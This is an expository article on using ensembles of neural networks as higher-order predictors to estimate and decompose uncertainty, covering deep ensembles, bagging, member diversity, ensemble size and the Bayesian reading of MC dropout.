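# Ensembles as higher-order predictors: using the predictions of several models to estimate uncertainty

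## From several predictions to a distribution over predictions

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models that each make a prediction for the same input. Practitioners usually average the predictions, since the average tends to be more accurate than a typical single model. An ensemble can also help estimate how uncertain a prediction is, and why. For this, the individual predictions matter as much as their average, because their differences contain information that the average lacks.

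A single model's output is a poor guide to uncertainty. A neural network that sorts inputs into classes normally ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities summing to one. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warn that people often mistake these probabilities for the model's confidence. In their two-class example, a network assigns one class a probability of 1 for an input far from all of its training data, because the fitted curve happens to continue in that direction.

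A single prediction of 50% doesn't show why the model is uncertain. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. If the model outputs 50%, the scan may be truly ambiguous, or it may be clear to any doctor but not to the model. In an ensemble of eight models, all eight might output 50% for the ambiguous scan, whereas four might output 0% and four 100% for the clear one. The average is 50% in both cases, but more training scans could well fix the uncertainty about the clear scan and would do nothing for the ambiguous one.

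### First-order and higher-order predictors

A first-order predictor is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \Delta\mathcal{Y}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible outcomes and $\Delta\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of probability distributions over those outcomes. It takes an input and returns one distribution, as ordinary probabilistic classifiers do. A higher-order predictor is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \Delta\Delta\mathcal{Y}$, which takes an input and returns a distribution over distributions. In the X-ray case there are two outcomes, so a single number between 0 and 1, the probability of a cast, describes a whole distribution. The first-order predictor returns one such number, and the higher-order predictor returns a probability distribution over the interval from 0 to 1.

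A model that outputs a distribution over predictions has several names in the literature. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) call it a second-order or "level-2" predictor, and say that its output should be more concentrated the more certain the learner is about the true distribution.

An ensemble becomes a higher-order predictor with almost no work. Call each of the $M$ models a member, and call the probabilities $f_m(x)$ that a member assigns to the outcomes its predicted distribution. Then the ensemble's higher-order prediction is

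$$g(x) = \mathrm{Unif}(f_1(x), \ldots, f_M(x)),$$

where Unif means that each of the $M$ predicted distributions carries weight $1/M$. Ahdritz and colleagues use this formula in their experiments, with eight members. For the ambiguous scan, $g(x)$ places all of its weight on 0.5. For the other scan it places half on 0 and half on 1.

Distributions over three outcomes, say cast, splint and no treatment, can be drawn as points in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one outcome, and the centre represents a probability of one third for each. The general term for this shape is the probability simplex, and an ensemble's prediction for one input is a set of $M$ points on it. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) illustrates the desired patterns. The points should cluster near a corner when the input is familiar and clear, cluster near the centre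 when it is familiar but the classes overlap, and scatter when it is unlike the training data. The last case arises under distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The ensemble's disagreement is the spread of the points around their average.

Malinin and colleagues call these patterns desired, and no theorem guarantees that a given ensemble will show them. The formula for $g$ applies to any $M$ models, including eight copies of the same network, whose points would coincide on every input.

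The builder also has some choice in what counts as a point. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026), ensembles are the most common way to represent second-order uncertainty in machine learning. But the classifier studied there gives one distribution for every pairing of an ensemble member with an anchor, a reference example to which the input is compared. One can average over the anchors to get one point per member, average over the members to get one point per anchor, or keep every pairing as a separate point. For the same underlying predictions, the resulting shapes range from nearly Gaussian to almost uniform. So anyone who reports "the spread" has to specify which predictions went into it.

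### Two meanings of "mixture"

The word "mixture" causes avoidable confusion in this field. In ordinary statistical usage a mixture is one distribution over outcomes: pick a component at random, draw an outcome from it, and the mixture gives the chances of each result. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, use the word in this way. Their paper introduced the deep ensemble (networks of one architecture trained on the same data from different random seeds) as a method for estimating uncertainty. They treat the ensemble as a uniformly weighted mixture model and combine the members as

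$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x).$$

Ahdritz and colleagues instead use "mixture" to mean the distribution over distributions, before averaging. It is clearest to call the $M$ predicted distributions, kept separate with their weights, the predicted mixture, and to call $\bar{p}$ the averaged prediction. On the simplex, the predicted mixture is a set of weighted points, and the averaged prediction is their weighted mean.

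Averaging the members' predictions discards information about how they are spread out. Three predictions at the three corners of the triangle have the same average as three predictions that are all in the middle. This loss doesn't matter for some purposes. The average is enough to predict the next single outcome, because drawing a member at random and then drawing an outcome from its prediction produces each outcome with exactly its averaged probability.

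Averaging the predictions loses information about how two labels for the same input are related. Suppose two doctors independently read the scan. If the true chance of each doctor recommending a cast is 50%, the four possible pairs of opinions are equally likely. If the scan is clear one way or the other, the doctors always agree, and the only uncertainty is which recommendation they both make. The predicted mixture distinguishes these two cases, but the averaged prediction is the same for both. Ahdritz and colleagues call a set of $k$ independent labels for one input a $k$-snapshot, so the two opinions form a 2-snapshot.

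In regression, where the outcome is a number, information can be lost a second time. The averaged prediction is an average of $M$ Gaussians, which may have several peaks, and for convenience Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace it with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. If two members predict means of 0 and 4, each with variance 1, the replacement has mean 2 and variance 5. Two members that both predict a mean of 2 and a variance of 5 would give the same result.

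Distillation can cause the same loss. Running $M$ networks takes roughly $M$ times as much computation as running one, so engineers often distil an ensemble by training one network to imitate it. If this student network learns only the average, it keeps the gain in accuracy and the estimate of overall uncertainty, but Malinin and colleagues point out that the diversity of the members can't be recovered from it. They instead train the student to output a Dirichlet distribution, which belongs to a standard family of distributions over the simplex. They concede that this family may be too limited to capture everything an ensemble does.

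### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The two X-ray situations correspond to the old distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A person about to toss a fair coin has aleatoric uncertainty about the result. If they know instead that the coin has two identical faces but haven't looked at it yet, their uncertainty is epistemic, and looking at the coin removes it. Malinin and colleagues call these two kinds "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty".

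Many authors add that epistemic uncertainty is reducible and aleatoric uncertainty is not. But *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) argues that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge, and traces the two words back to rival views of probability, as a stable frequency or as a degree of belief. For example, a scan that is ambiguous alone might be clear to a doctor who also had a scan from another angle. *Machine Learning* (2025), which compares how physicists and machine learning researchers treat uncertainty, notes that machine learning researchers usually tie epistemic uncertainty to a trained model's parameters, which more training data would determine more precisely.

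In practice, we can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by fixing the input. Let $f^*(x)$ be the true distribution of outcomes given exactly the information in $x$. Any randomness in $f^*(x)$ is aleatoric for that problem. In the X-ray example, Ahdritz and colleagues take $f^*(x)$ to be the distribution of opinions among all doctors, so a scan is ambiguous to the extent that doctors would disagree about it. On this account, nature has only aleatoric uncertainty, and any epistemic uncertainty belongs to the predictor.

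Putting numbers on these ideas requires a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The common choice is Shannon entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{y} p_y \log_2 p_y,$$

which comes out in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47, and a certain outcome has 0. The entropy of the averaged prediction serves as the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two estimates the epistemic part. (In regression, variance usually takes the place of entropy.) For the cast example the arithmetic runs as follows.

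| Members' probabilities of a cast | Averaged prediction | Total (bits) | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| half 10%, half 90% | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| half 0%, half 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every number in the table is computed from the predictions alone, so if eight members made identical wrong predictions, their estimated epistemic uncertainty would be zero.

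### Scoring and calibration

The numbers depend only on the predictions, so the predictions still have to be compared with real outcomes. Two standard tools do this for first-order predictors. One is the proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the predicted distribution is the true one. Suppose 70% of doctors would put a cast on a certain limb. The Brier score here is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 for a cast and 0 for no cast, and lower is better. Predicting 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for predicting 50% and 0.30 for predicting 100%. The absolute difference is not a proper score, because predicting 70% gives 0.42 while predicting 100% gives 0.30, so a model trained on it would learn to exaggerate. Log likelihood, the score behind the usual cross-entropy loss for training classifiers, is also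 proper, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out.

The other tool is calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies among inputs that receive the same prediction. If a model outputs 50% for two hundred scans and about a hundred of those patients need a cast, the model is calibrated at 50%. A calibrated model isn't necessarily accurate. If 30% of all patients need a cast, a model that outputs 30% for every scan is perfectly calibrated but can't tell patients apart.

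Neither tool can distinguish the two X-ray situations when applied to the averaged prediction. Half the patients get casts in both a group of ambiguous scans and an even blend of clear ones, so a 50% prediction is calibrated for either group and has the same expected Brier score of 0.25. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, higher-order calibration, which requires the predicted mixture to match the actual spread of outcome distributions across all inputs that receive that prediction.

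### Bayesian posteriors and ensembles

Bayesian statistics produced higher-order predictions long before ensembles did. A Bayesian begins with a prior, a weighting of the candidate models, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. Suppose three candidates end up with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and for a new scan they predict a cast with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Giving each prediction the weight of its model yields a distribution over distributions. Its average, 0.65, is called the Bayesian model average. Real posteriors cover too many models to list, and *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) explains that one normally has only samples from them. An ensemble of $M$ equally weighted members then approximates the full posterior.

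Ahdritz and colleagues observe that every Bayesian model is in this way a higher-order predictor. They extend the reasoning to ensembles and cite the two papers that most later work builds on. In one, Gal and Ghahramani introduce MC dropout, which leaves dropout (the random switching-off of units in a network) active at prediction time and runs the network repeatedly, counting each pass as a member of the ensemble. They derive the method as an approximation to a Bayesian posterior. In the other, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They note that Bayesian averaging assumes the true model is among the candidates and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines models and may do better when the true model is not among them.

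MC dropout's Bayesian interpretation does not by itself give its spread a firmer meaning than a deep ensemble's. The usual Bayesian guarantee, that the posterior concentrates on the truth as data accumulate, holds only if the candidates include the truth and the computation is at least roughly exact. Ahdritz and colleagues stress that both conditions are hard to check or meet with large, flexible models. In practice, the spread needs testing against data however the members were produced.

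### The order of the work

The Python library *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) divides uncertainty estimation into steps: modify a model so that it expresses uncertainty, represent that uncertainty, quantify it and use it to make decisions, then evaluate the result. Building an ensemble estimate involves much the same steps. The members come from separate training runs or from repeated passes through one network, and their predictions go into formulas like those behind the table above. These formulas return numbers for any set of members, so the builder next has to work out what disagreement between these particular members measures and test the estimates against real outcomes, preferably with several labels for each input. After that, the estimates can guide decisions, such as which scans go to a radiologist and which are worth paying several doctors to label.

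## Training the members: the deep ensemble recipe

Building a deep ensemble requires a way to train one good probabilistic network and enough computation to repeat the training several times. The procedure of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues has five steps.

1. Take a network that outputs a probability distribution over outcomes, and choose a proper scoring rule as its training loss.
2. Make $M$ copies, five by default, each with its own random starting weights.
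3. Train every copy separately on the full training set, shuffling the data differently for each.
4. Optionally, train on slightly altered inputs as well (adversarial training).
5. For a new input, average the $M$ predicted distributions with equal weights.

The copies train independently, so they can run at the same time on different machines. An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy already meets the first condition, so turning it into an ensemble only requires rerunning the training script with new seeds.

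Adversarial training shifts each training input slightly in a direction that raises the loss. The altered input is

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\epsilon$ is 1% of the input's range, or 2.55 for pixel values from 0 to 255. The network trains on $x$ and $x'$ with the same label, which discourages abrupt changes in its predictions near the training data. The benefit was uneven. Adversarial training improved results at every ensemble size on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly and mattered less as the ensemble grew. It made no significant difference on the regression benchmarks.

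### Learning a variance in regression

A regression network usually predicts a single number and minimises squared error, so it gives no distribution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead use a network with two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and treat the outcome as a draw from the Gaussian with that mean and variance. The loss for one training point is the negative log likelihood,

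$$\ell = \frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

The second term penalises errors, but less when the predicted variance is large. The first term stops the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. If the mean misses the outcome by 2, the loss (without the constant) is 2 for a predicted variance of 1, about 1.19 for a variance of 4 and about 1.51 for a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, which is 4 here, so over many similar inputs the network learns how large its squared errors typically are. In code, a softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, keeps the variance positive, and a small floor such as $10^{-6}$ prevents numerical instability.

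The averaged prediction is then a mixture of $M$ Gaussians, with mean and variance

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2.$$

The mixture's variance is the members' average variance plus the spread of their means. Replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance makes intervals easy to compute, but it distorts the prediction when the members disagree. Consider again two members with means of 0 and 4 and a variance of 1 each. An outcome between 1 and 3 has a probability of about 16% under the mixture, but about 35% under the single Gaussian, which has mean 2 and variance 5. The single Gaussian's most likely value is 2, which is two standard deviations from either member's mean. Its 95% interval, from −2.4 to 6.4, is also too wide, covering about 99% of the mixture. The distortion is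 smaller when the members are closer. A mixture of two equal-variance Gaussians has only one peak if their means are no more than two standard deviations apart. It is safest to store every member's mean and variance and compute the single Gaussian only when needed.

It is common to train the members on squared error and use the spread of their predictions as the entire variance, but this spread leaves out noise in the outcome. It can be tiny wherever the members agree, however noisy the data. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used this method with five networks on the Year Prediction MSD dataset, the 80% intervals contained only 20% of the outcomes. On the Boston housing data, the negative log likelihood (lower is better) was 17.28 for five such networks and 10.61 for ten, compared with 2.55 for a single network with a learned variance and 2.41 for five of those.

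Engineers still use the shortcut. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trains ten networks without a variance output and reports bands of two standard deviations around their mean. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for computer-aided engineering simulations, also omits the variance output but warns that the ensemble's spread isn't automatically a calibrated error interval.

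### Why every member trains on all the data

Older ensembles got much of their variety from the data. In bagging, each member trains on a bootstrap sample, which is $N$ random draws with replacement from a training set of $N$ examples. The chance that a given example is never drawn is $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37% for large $N$, so a bootstrap sample holds only about 63% of the distinct examples. Losing the rest can be worthwhile for models that would otherwise come out nearly identical. Neural networks can reach many different solutions from the same data, so they don't need to lose examples to get variety.

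Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, measured how much less accurate bagging is than using different starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a single network was 77.1% accurate. Four networks with different starting weights reached 80.7% together, while four bagged networks reached 78.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the single network reached 60.2%, the four with different starting weights 66.5%, and the four bagged networks 62.1%. Combining bagging with different starting weights was also worse than using different starting weights alone.

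A bootstrap sample repeats some training images and omits others. Lee and colleagues found that the omissions were mainly responsible for the loss of accuracy. When they retrained on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, about 63% of the training set, accuracy fell by about as much as it had with bootstrap samples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also found that bagging made their results worse, and *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports the same for all of its bagging experiments.

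Training on identical data does have a cost for the uncertainty estimate. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) writes the prediction of member $i$ as

$$\hat{f}_i(x) = f(x) + \epsilon_{\text{classical}} + \epsilon_{\text{optim},i}.$$

The last term comes from the random initialization and data order, and differs between members. The middle term comes from noise in the training outcomes and is the same for all of them. If the training set contains several unusually high measurements near $x$, every member will tend to predict too high there, and their spread will not reflect this shared error. The proposed remedy is to train a normal deep ensemble and then repeat a small part of each member's training on new data. Bagging's lower accuracy doesn't mean that different seeds capture all the uncertainty due to limited data.

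### Why different seeds give different functions

Changing the seed produces usefully different networks, even though they share an architecture, a dataset and a loss, and end up about equally accurate. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) explain the differences through the loss landscape, the training loss pictured as a surface over all possible weights. The surface has many low regions, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. By contrast, many approximate Bayesian methods explore only the area around one solution.

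To test this explanation, Fort and colleagues compared the networks' predictions as well as their weights, because different weights can produce the same function. Snapshots from a single training run on CIFAR-10 mostly agreed. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed on many more images, and their weight vectors were almost at right angles. Fort and colleagues also varied a finished network by using dropout, moving its weights in random directions, or sampling from a Gaussian fitted to the weights from the last part of training. Some of these variations had weights far from the original's but still made similar predictions.

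The differences remained when CIFAR-10 networks were given images of house numbers from SVHN, which belong to none of their classes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the predicted distributions are from their average, was 0.384 for independent runs, compared with 0.153 for snapshots of one run, 0.155 for random directions, and 0.087 and 0.034 for two kinds of Gaussian fit.

Earlier researchers had found curved paths of low loss connecting separate solutions. Fort and colleagues confirmed that accuracy is fairly constant along such a path, but the predictions change, so the solutions at its ends are different functions.

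However, training networks independently doesn't make their errors independent. Two ten-class classifiers that are each 90% accurate would give different labels for about 19% of images if their errors were independent. Fort and colleagues derived this kind of limit and found that their independently trained networks disagreed less often than it predicts.

A seed normally sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Fort and colleagues varied them separately and found that both make the members differ, the starting weights more so. In language models, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that varying the data order as well as the starting weights increased the spread by only about 4% on average. The paper defines spread as the members' average loss minus the loss of their combined prediction.

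Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained networks that shared the first part of a run and then continued separately. If $b/T$ is the shared fraction of training, the fraction of the spread lost was approximately

$$0.857\,(b/T)^{0.445}.$$

Sharing the first half of training among the members reduces their spread by about 63%, and sharing only the first tenth reduces it by about 31%. Much of the difference between members therefore depends on what happens early in training.

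Training with different seeds doesn't always make the members disagree much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies networks for data made up of nodes and links. The ensembles' estimated epistemic uncertainty was close to zero, while their estimated aleatoric uncertainty stayed relatively large. Ensembling improved likelihoods modestly, mainly because averaging made the predictions slightly more accurate. It is worth checking that the members disagree before relying on a seed ensemble for a new kind of model.

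### Forcing the members apart

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested that explicitly making the networks less alike might improve the ensemble further. There is a simple argument for this. For log loss,

$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average member loss} - \text{diversity},$$

where diversity is never negative and is zero when all the members make the same prediction. More diversity helps if the members don't get worse by the same amount or more.

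Rewarding diversity during training usually makes ensembles of large classifiers worse. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, using four ways to reward or penalise diversity. Rewarding diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, three-network ensembles were 71.49% accurate with standard training, 71.10% with a moderate reward for diversity and 70.16% with a strong one. Penalising diversity left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles equally good or better.

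Abe and colleagues attribute this to predictions that are already confident and correct. Suppose four members each give the true class a probability of 0.99, so the log loss of their average is 0.01. They can become more diverse only if at least one of them moves away from the right answer. If one drops to 0.5, the average falls to about 0.87 and the loss rises to 0.14. Large classifiers make many such predictions, and the diversity reward affects these as well as the wrong ones. In regression, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, Abe and colleagues found that large networks can benefit from forced diversity.

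Training the members jointly, to minimise the loss of their averaged prediction, also tends to make the ensemble worse. When Lee and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 77.1%, about the level of a single network. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) attributes the problem to members shifting their outputs relative to one another in ways that inflate their apparent diversity.

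Mixing architectures is less risky because it need not make any member worse. Abe and colleagues built over a thousand ensembles from networks of similar accuracy but different designs, and found that these did slightly better than ensembles of a single design. Using better networks helped much more, even though better networks disagree less.

These studies mostly evaluate the averaged prediction. Someone who uses disagreement as a warning signal might accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for more disagreement. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried a diversity reward in language models and found that disagreement grew mainly because individual members got worse, so the increase was largely a product of the training method.

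### The original experiments

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared deep ensembles with MC dropout and, for regression, with probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method. Each ensemble had five members. The regression networks were tiny by current standards, with one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest datasets. They averaged results over 20 random train-test splits on most of the ten regression datasets, and took the other methods' scores from the original papers. Some of the results appear below, with root mean squared error (RMSE) measuring the accuracy of the predicted mean. Lower is better throughout.

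| Dataset | RMSE, MC dropout | RMSE, deep ensemble | Neg. log likelihood, MC dropout | Neg. log likelihood, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.46 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 5.23 | 6.03 | 3.04 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.95 | −1.20 |
| Yacht | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.18 |

The ensemble had a better average likelihood on eight of the ten datasets and a worse RMSE on eight, though many of the differences were within the error bars. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues think the RMSE was worse because their networks optimise likelihood instead of squared error. The Gaussian loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so it gives less weight to points with high predicted variance. Their comparison only partly supports this explanation. Five networks trained on squared error had a better RMSE on the energy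 data (1.61 against 2.09) but a worse one on the yacht data (2.78 against 1.58).

Another experiment tested networks on classes absent from their training data. Networks trained on MNIST digits received letters from the NotMNIST set, and networks trained on SVHN house numbers received CIFAR-10 photographs of objects. A good model should be unsure about all of these. As Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added members, the ensemble's entropy on unseen classes rose much faster than that of MC dropout with the same number of passes. MC dropout still gave some letters an entropy near zero, meaning it assigned almost all the probability to a single digit.

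This test used the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty rather than disagreement among the members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues examined disagreement only by looking at example images. The members disagreed most about letters that don't look like any digit and agreed about the letter I, which resembles a 1.

They also tested whether users could rely on confident predictions. They mixed MNIST digits with NotMNIST letters, kept only the predictions above a confidence threshold, and measured their accuracy. Every prediction for a letter counted as an error, so a model did well only if it gave letters low confidence. MC dropout's accuracy was low even at high thresholds, and the deep ensemble's was considerably higher. These results supported deep ensembles as a strong and simple baseline, but the experiments tested only the averaged prediction.

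### How many members to train

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues varied the number of members from one to ten in their ImageNet experiment. The last two columns below give the fraction of the improvement from one member to ten that each ensemble size achieved.

| Members | Top-1 error | Neg. log likelihood | Share of error gain | Share of likelihood gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.17% | 0.959 | 0% | 0% |
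| 2 | 20.46% | 0.867 | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 19.71% | 0.836 | 70% | 72% |
| 5 | 19.10% | 0.809 | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | 18.68% | 0.789 | 100% | 100% |

An ensemble of five members achieves 88% of the gain from ten, with half the compute. This is close to what we would expect if the members were independent draws. The average of $M$ independent draws has $1/M$ of the variance of one draw, so averaging removes a fraction $1 - 1/M$ of the variance. That is 80% for five members and 90% for ten, so five members would achieve 89% of the reduction from ten.

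Later studies found similar curves. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect the log loss to approach its limit as a power law in the number of members, $M$. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier fits as $L(M) = E + F/M^{\mu}$, with $\mu$ around 0.8 in computer vision and just over 1 in language modelling. In vision, a curve fitted to ensembles of at most four members accurately predicted the loss of ensembles with up to 64.

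A builder can use this to estimate how much adding members would reduce the loss. If $\mu$ is 1, the loss of an infinitely large ensemble is twice the loss with two members, minus the loss with one. For the ImageNet figures, this gives a limit of 0.775 and predicts 0.793 for ten members, close to the measured 0.789.

The disagreement between members is harder to estimate than their average. With few members the estimate is too small, because it measures spread around the members' own mean instead of the mean of all the networks the training procedure could have produced. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the spread by $M/(M-1)$, which doubles it for two members and increases it by 25% for five. They note that the correction is exact only for variances and independent members. The correction matters mostly when comparing ensembles of different sizes.

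The correction doesn't remove random error, which can be large for any one input. If the members' predictions were independent draws from a Gaussian, the estimated variance would have a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, or about 71% for five members, 47% for ten and 25% for 32. An ensemble of five can therefore reach nearly all the available accuracy but still give only a rough estimate of the variance for a particular scan.

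Recent experiments on the quality of uncertainty estimates disagree about how many members are enough:

- *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) found that four models generally matched ten at estimating epistemic uncertainty on multiple-choice questions.
- In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the correlation score for epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.05 with one member to 0.29 with five, then only to 0.32 with twenty. The average width of the probability intervals kept growing, from 0.11 with five members to 0.20 with twenty.
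- *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) needed 32 members before its uncertainty scores settled, and one dataset occasionally gave miscalibrated results even with 64. Members of a shallow ensemble share most of their weights, so they are not directly comparable to separately trained networks.

Part of the difference is probably because the studies use different measures. A correlation can be good if the estimates put inputs in roughly the right order, but likelihood also depends on the size of the variance for each input, so noisy estimates harm it more. The growing intervals are a further problem, because a threshold chosen with five members may not suit twenty.

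*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of forecasts of the El Niño climate cycle, found that ensembling appears to be worth more when training data are scarce. Language model developers have become interested in ensembles because their computing budgets are growing faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, trained on 200 million tokens (word fragments), was 3.75 times as data efficient as the standard recipe.

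Baron and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between larger models, longer training and more members. With $U$ distinct tokens of text, a second member becomes worthwhile at about $1.4 \times 10^4 \times U^{1.9}$ arithmetic operations and a third at about $4.8 \times 10^4 \times U^{1.9}$. For 100 million tokens, that is roughly $2 \times 10^{19}$ and $8 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and each further $8 \times 10^{19}$ makes about one more member worthwhile. They fitted the rule to models of at most 398 million parameters. The rule aims for the lowest loss, so it doesn't determine how many members a good uncertainty estimate needs.

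Five members is still a common choice, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), because returns diminish while computation, memory and storage grow in proportion to $M$. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) argues that one larger network can give the same benefits. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that adapting or running even a few large pretrained models can require too much computation to be practical, so deep ensembles are often limited to moderate-sized models trained from scratch.

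## Getting members more cheaply: dropout and shared weights

Every member of a deep ensemble adds computation, so builders often use methods that get their members from one network, or from networks that share most of their weights. These methods save computation at different stages. MC dropout needs only one training run but many passes for each prediction, while distillation reduces the computation for each prediction but needs a full ensemble first. Members that share more weights also tend to make more similar predictions, so these methods can lose much of the spread that the builder wanted.

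### Dropout as a distribution over weights

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting by setting randomly chosen units to zero, with a new choice for each training example. Normally it is turned off after training, and the weights are multiplied by the probability of keeping a unit because all units are now active. MC dropout leaves it on.

Zeroing a unit has the same effect as zeroing every weight that carries its output to the next layer. Gal and Ghahramani therefore treat dropout as a random choice of weight matrices. If $V$ is the learned weight matrix of a layer with $K$ inputs, and $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, one pass uses

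$$W = V\,\mathrm{diag}(z_1,\ldots,z_K), \qquad z_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p).$$

Each $z_j$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so each column of $W$ is either the learned column or all zeros. A layer with 20 inputs has over a million possible matrices. We write $\omega$ for all of the network's weights and $q(\omega)$ for the distribution that dropout gives them.

A Bayesian would want the posterior $p(\omega \mid X, Y)$, the distribution over weights given the training inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network. Variational inference instead takes a simpler family of distributions and looks for the one closest to the posterior, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is equivalent to minimising

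$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y \mid X,\omega)\,d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big).$$

The first term rewards weights that explain the data, and the second penalises distance from the prior $p(\omega)$. Gal and Ghahramani use dropout's $q$ as the simpler family and adjust $V$ to minimise the sum. They turn this sum into a usable training loss in three steps.

1. Split the first term into a sum over the $N$ training examples, and estimate each integral with a single random draw of weights, $\hat\omega_n$. This is one ordinary dropout pass.
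2. Approximate the second term by a penalty on squared weights. For layer $i$ it is $\frac{p_i l^2}{2}\|V_i\|^2 + \frac{l^2}{2}\|m_i\|^2$, where $m_i$ holds the biases and $l$ is the prior's length-scale, a constant that sets how quickly the functions it favours tend to vary.
3. Divide everything by $\tau N$, where $\tau$ is the precision, the inverse of the variance of the noise in the outcomes.

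The result is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\frac{-\log p(y_n \mid x_n,\hat\omega_n)}{\tau} + \sum_i\left(\frac{p_i l^2}{2\tau N}\|V_i\|^2 + \frac{l^2}{2\tau N}\|m_i\|^2\right).$$

Ordinary dropout training with weight decay minimises the average loss plus a constant $\lambda$ times the squared weights. This has the same form as the variational objective, so training a network this way also carries out the variational optimisation. The bias penalty in the variational objective lacks the factor $p_i$, so an exact match needs a separate decay strength for the biases, which Gal and Ghahramani allow for in their appendix.

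The Bayesian model behind this derivation is a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep one feeds the output of one such process into another. The network's nonlinearity determines which functions are more probable under the prior, so two networks with the same dropout rate but different nonlinearities can have quite different uncertainty far from the data.

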